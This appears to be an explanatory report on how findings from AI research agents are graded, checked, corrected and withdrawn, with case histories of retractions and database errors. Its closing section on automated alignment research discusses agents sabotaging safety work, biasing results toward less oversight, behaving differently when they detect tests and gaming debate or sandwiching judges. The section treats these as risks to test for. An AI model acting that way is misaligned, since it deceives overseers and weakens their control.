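M17 is mainly about misuse. Commercial cloud laboratories let customers design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and screening of these orders is still largely voluntary. The roadmap describes a proposal for these laboratories to check who their customers are through a consortium modelled on the one gene-synthesis companies set up. As part of the same check, laboratories could also ask for a claim's status before running a risky experiment.

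M18 addresses who is accountable when one institution's agent operates another's instruments. It would need agent identities that others can verify and signed records that nobody can alter.

These aims are sensible, but the roadmap describes each milestone in a few words and gives no threshold for meeting it. Two laboratories could both claim to have achieved M15 after doing very different amounts of checking.

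The reporting checklist from Ding and colleagues is more specific. It asks the authors of any paper about a research agent for eight disclosures.

| Disclosure | Problem it guards against | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human labour | A list of those points |
| Code | A run nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs |
| Seeds or logs | A run nobody can reproduce | Enough to rerun the work |
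| How the team checked novelty | Exaggerated novelty | The method and a sample that someone checked |
| Attempts and selection | Reporting only the best result | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing |
| Baseline | A comparison that is too easy | Its source and how much tuning it had |
| Reviewer | A system approving its own work | A reviewer separate from the system that made the claim |
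| Hypotheses | Choosing questions to suit the results | A dated record made in advance |

Ding and colleagues measured how many of 24 systems met each of the first five items. The item met most often was reporting where people stepped in, which 88% of teams did. Nobody has measured how often systems meet the last three items.

Under the checklist, a link to code is not enough without the scripts and data needed to rerun the result, and a screenshot doesn't count as a log. These details make the checklist a better starting point than M15, because a journal could adopt it now and a reviewer could apply it in an afternoon. But a team could satisfy every item and still be wrong about a crystal, because the checklist covers disclosure and doesn't require a new measurement. M15 would go further, but it depends on shared systems that mostly don't exist yet. Neither proposal explains how to withdraw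 a claim.

Current rules mostly govern how people use AI to write. Journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, and many require researchers to disclose AI assistance. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that analyses have found these policies do little to curb undisclosed use, and they suggest that software should record AI contributions automatically. The US National Institutes of Health announced in 2025 that it would not consider grant applications substantially developed by AI, and limited each researcher to six applications a year. This keeps the agency's reviewers from being overwhelmed by proposals, but it doesn't test whether any finding is true.

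AI companies largely decide for themselves when to publish a result and when to withdraw it. OpenAI keeps a public history of changes to its mathematics papers, which at least lets readers see what it has withdrawn.

### The cost of checking

One objection is that such rules would slow down useful work. If replicating a finding costs $20,000, replicating 1,000 candidates would cost $20 million, and a good idea could go untested for years.

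But the grades don't require this. A team can publish candidates immediately, and anyone can follow them up. Replication is needed only when someone wants to do something that would be hard to undo, and most candidates never get that far. Even then, a hospital with no other treatment for a dying patient might reasonably accept weaker evidence than a company choosing a paint.

A more difficult objection is that the rules would favour rich institutions. A large company can pay an outside laboratory to repeat its work, while a small university may have no partner with the right equipment. Access to computing power and AI models is also uneven. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that Europe's public computing power for large-scale AI is concentrated in a few places, and that some regions cannot count on access to the leading commercial models.

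The lower grades cost little to obtain, because software can keep the logs and a colleague can do the internal check. Funders could pay for replication directly. The US National Science Foundation is setting up a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, and the roadmap proposes small, portable laboratory modules for institutions with few resources. Poorer laboratories also have more to lose without the grades, because they are less able to recover from a year spent on somebody else's mistake.

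This doesn't remove the unfairness, because a small group's true finding could remain only internally checked for years if nobody tries to repeat it. The record should therefore distinguish "nobody has tried" from "two laboratories tried and failed", so that readers don't assume a finding failed replication when nobody had the money to attempt it.

### How long corrections take

A finding's status also has to drop promptly when the evidence for it weakens. OpenAI did this well in October, when it withdrew the three mathematics papers over a sign error less than a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that two of the papers depended on a construction the error had invalidated.

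Journals usually take much longer to retract a paper, even when it has nothing to do with AI. In September 2026 *Nature* retracted a June 2025 paper on how the atmosphere's demand for water worsens droughts, according to Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026).

| Claim | Published | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
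| Three OpenAI mathematics papers | October 2026 | OpenAI withdrew them | Under a day |
| LK-99 | July 2023 | Other laboratories explained the evidence | About a month |
| The drought paper | June 2025 | *Nature* retracted it | 15 months |
| MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ | January 2025 | A critic published a reanalysis | Over a year |
| A-Lab's 41 compounds | November 2023 | *Nature* published a correction | Just over two years |
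| GNoME's crystals | November 2023 | Critics called for a retraction | Uncorrected after two years |

The times aren't strictly comparable. For LK-99 and MatterGen they end when outsiders published their findings, not when the original team corrected anything.

In the A-Lab case, correcting the paper took much longer than finding its problems. Critics published their full analysis in March 2024, but the correction did not appear until January 2026, according to Helix, a magazine from Northwestern University. The paper's original claims stood uncorrected for 26 months, about 22 of them after the critique was published. GNoME followed a similar course. Cheetham and Seshadri published their critique in April 2024, and calls for retraction drew wider attention in December 2025.

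Some delay was reasonable, because the A-Lab team's reanalysis took time to do and to review. It is also much easier to agree on a sign error than on whether a disordered crystal counts as the predicted one. But readers didn't need to wait for the final count to learn that there was a serious dispute.

Journals can already publish an "expression of concern" while they investigate a paper. Similarly, a claim could be marked "disputed" within days of a specific objection that others can check. The notice would link to the objection and any reply. Requiring specifics would make it harder for a rival to damage a good result with vague complaints.

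People who find errors also need a reason to report them. Retraction Watch's *Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature's retraction* reports that critics of a *Nature* paper on birdsong flagged problems a year and a half before the journal retracted it, and that the editors refused to name them in the notice. One editor said the journal had retracted the paper for unrelated reasons. In the A-Lab correction by Szymanski and colleagues, *Nature* at least thanks the people who raised the issues. A public record that credits each successful objection would take very little effort.

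### The paper that MIT disowned

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a large company that gave its materials scientists an AI tool. The paper claimed to have tracked about a thousand scientists before and after they received the tool. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, it reported that the scientists discovered 44% more materials and that the output of the top tenth rose by 81%. It also reported 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes.

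*The Atlantic*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Nature*'s news section covered the paper, and leading economists praised it. Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Robert Palgrave, the chemist who had criticised A-Lab, voiced doubts in December 2024. He wondered, among other things, how a second-year student had obtained such sensitive data from a large company.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of the review, citing student privacy, so outsiders still can't tell exactly what was wrong.

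The most important question was whether the data came from where the paper said they did, and a confidential call to the company could have answered it without anyone repeating the study. Under the four grades, the paper would have remained a candidate until someone independent had seen the data, and journalists and policymakers could have described it that way. The same applies to an agent that reports results from a confidential dataset. If the data must stay secret, their owner can still let an auditor inspect them.

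Economists could judge the paper's statistics well, but a materials chemist was more likely to notice that its account of materials research was odd. An internal check should therefore include someone who knows the subject being measured as well as someone who knows the method.

### Where old versions survive

Correcting a paper doesn't correct every copy of it. In June 2026 the version of A-Lab's paper on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of research articles, had the new title, and its abstract reported 36 compounds from 57 targets. But a one-sentence summary just below still contained the claim that A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds" from 58 targets (Szymanski and colleagues). The summary also kept the word "novel", which the correction had qualified.

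Other copies had not changed at all. In June, the University of Minnesota's record of the paper by Szymanski and colleagues still gave the original title and 41 compounds. The US Department of Energy's record also had the old title in February, soon after the correction. An AI system that reads only one of these pages gets no indication that there is a newer count.

Summaries can add mistakes. Helix wrote that a manual inspection of A-Lab's patterns had found a "12 percent rate of misattribution". According to the correction, 4 of 40 results (10%) were inconclusive, which doesn't mean they were wrong. Helix probably also counted the compound that the team removed for an unrelated reason.

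Databases can take even longer to update. In September 2021 mathematicians told the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre about five suspicious pairs of entries in its database of measured crystals. In each pair, two different compounds had almost exactly the same atomic coordinates. According to Kurlin's *Duplicate dilemma*, the centre updated its comments on the five pairs in February 2026, and journals have retracted only two of the papers involved.

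Kurlin, who worked on the detection method, thinks thousands of similar entries still need investigating. The centre's staff are less worried. In *Duplicate Dilemma*, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues point out that a database of published experiments should keep every measurement, including repeats. This is a good reason to keep most near-duplicates, but not to leave suspicious ones unmarked.

The centre's policy on retracted papers is a useful model for withdrawing other claims. The centre keeps the entry and adds a link to the retraction notice, so people can still see what was published. It removes the atomic coordinates so that a program searching for structures can't use the withdrawn data by accident.

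Old claims can also survive in AI agents, because many keep a memory of earlier conclusions. These agents usually retrieve whatever text is most similar to the question, and Ding and colleagues report that old and new versions of a fact can be almost equally similar to it. As a remedy, they describe a memory that records when each fact was valid and automatically retires any fact that a newer one contradicts. Compressing a memory can also drop a qualification, so "works with one type of cement" may become "works".

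An error that a model learned from its training data is harder to remove, since nobody can simply delete one sentence from the model. A model that learned about A-Lab before 2026 may well repeat the figure of 41. The practical solution is for agents to look up a claim's current status whenever they use it, instead of relying on memory. Databases could make this easier by giving each claim a permanent identifier and publishing its status in machine-readable form.

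### Whether to retract a finding that proved wrong

In July 2025 *Science* retracted a paper from about 15 years earlier that had reported bacteria able to use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Nobody had accused the researchers of fraud. Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* reports that the journal acted because later studies indicated that contamination had produced the results.

The authors all objected and stood by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, called the dispute a debate about interpretation, which is a normal part of science. The chemist Martyn Poliakoff asked whether the journal could instead have left the paper in place with a "health warning".

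*Science* had a reasonable case, because a reader who finds an old paper may not know about the studies that refuted it. But if journals retracted every paper whose conclusion proved wrong, they would have to withdraw a large part of the scientific literature. Many people also associate retraction with misconduct, so scientists might become less willing to admit honest mistakes.

The journal could make this choice less drastic by adding a separate status for refuted conclusions and keeping retraction for papers whose data or calculations nobody should use. The arsenic paper would still be hard to classify, because the two sides disagree about whether contamination affected the data or only the interpretation of the data.

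The calls to retract GNoME raise a similar question. Chawla's *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025), published in Chemical & Engineering News, reports that Kurlin's team found 1,224 pairs, 43 triplets and one set of four exact duplicates in GNoME's database. If these groups don't overlap, they amount to about 1,300 surplus entries, or roughly a third of 1% of the stable structures. Chawla also reports that more than 10% of the stable structures may be near-duplicates of known crystals.

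The exact duplicates suggest poor quality control, but removing them would hardly change the total. The near-duplicates and the many crystals that would probably be disordered are more serious because they undermine the claim that GNoME discovered hundreds of thousands of new materials.

A prominent correction would be better than a retraction. It should call the structures candidates, remove the exact duplicates, flag likely disorder and match each entry to its nearest known crystal. Chemists could then still use the calculations. Retraction would be justified if the underlying energies were unusable, but the critics have not shown that. The paper had around 1,000 citations after two years, so even a correction now would leave many outdated descriptions of it in circulation.

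### When the finding is about AI safety

AI agents can also do AI safety research, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safely handing this work to AI is very important and possible, but far from guaranteed.

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical work consists of experiments on AI models, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate other experimental science. Conceptual work involves reasoning about situations that nobody can safely test, such as how a much more capable system would behave if it had the chance to take control. Experts often disagree about such arguments, and no measurement settles them. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first help with the empirical work, and that the results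 will make it easier to trust them with the conceptual work.

Suppose an agent recommends letting the next model run experiments without human approval, because an automated monitor will catch any sabotage. Its report makes three assertions:

- the monitor caught 97 of 100 planted acts of sabotage;
- real sabotage would resemble the planted kind;
- the developer can therefore remove human approval.

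Another group can replicate the first assertion with new planted examples. The second is a judgement about something that may never have happened, and the third depends on that judgement. A reader could easily extend their confidence in the measured 97% to a recommendation that nobody has tested.

More testing helps only up to a point. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 tests, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, that figure may not apply outside testing.

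The agent may also be biased towards a particular answer. An ordinary laboratory error is as likely to make a material look worse as better. But if training has given a model aims that human oversight would obstruct, its mistakes in safety research could consistently favour less oversight. Carlsmith treats deliberate sabotage of this kind as one of the main ways automated alignment research could fail. Even an agent without such aims may favour conclusions its grader is likely to approve of, since training rewards approval.

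People can test for this bias by planting errors. They could give an agent 400 safety papers with one flaw each, half arguing for tighter controls on AI and half for looser ones. If the agent found 95% of the flaws in the first group but only 80% in the second, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups would have to be equally difficult, and the agent should not know it is being tested. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being watched, although sending selected cases to people restored much of the lost reliability.

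Researchers are also looking for ways to judge work that is beyond the judge's own expertise. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides, and a less capable judge decides between them. In sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system to answer difficult questions, and experts then mark the answers. This tests the method on questions experts can answer before anyone uses it on harder ones. Ding and colleagues warn that agents can game such methods and that the judges can become overconfident. Success on questions with known answers is encouraging, but it may not carry over to questions that no expert can answer.

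A safety claim of this kind should therefore never be marked "cleared for use" based on an argument alone, however many AI systems agree with it. The developer could first let the new model run experiments that people can undo, on computers without internet access, while people continue to approve everything else. If outside auditors found no serious problems after several months, the developer could extend the permission to slightly riskier work. Because the evidence would apply only to one model and one monitor, the permission should lapse whenever the developer replaces either.
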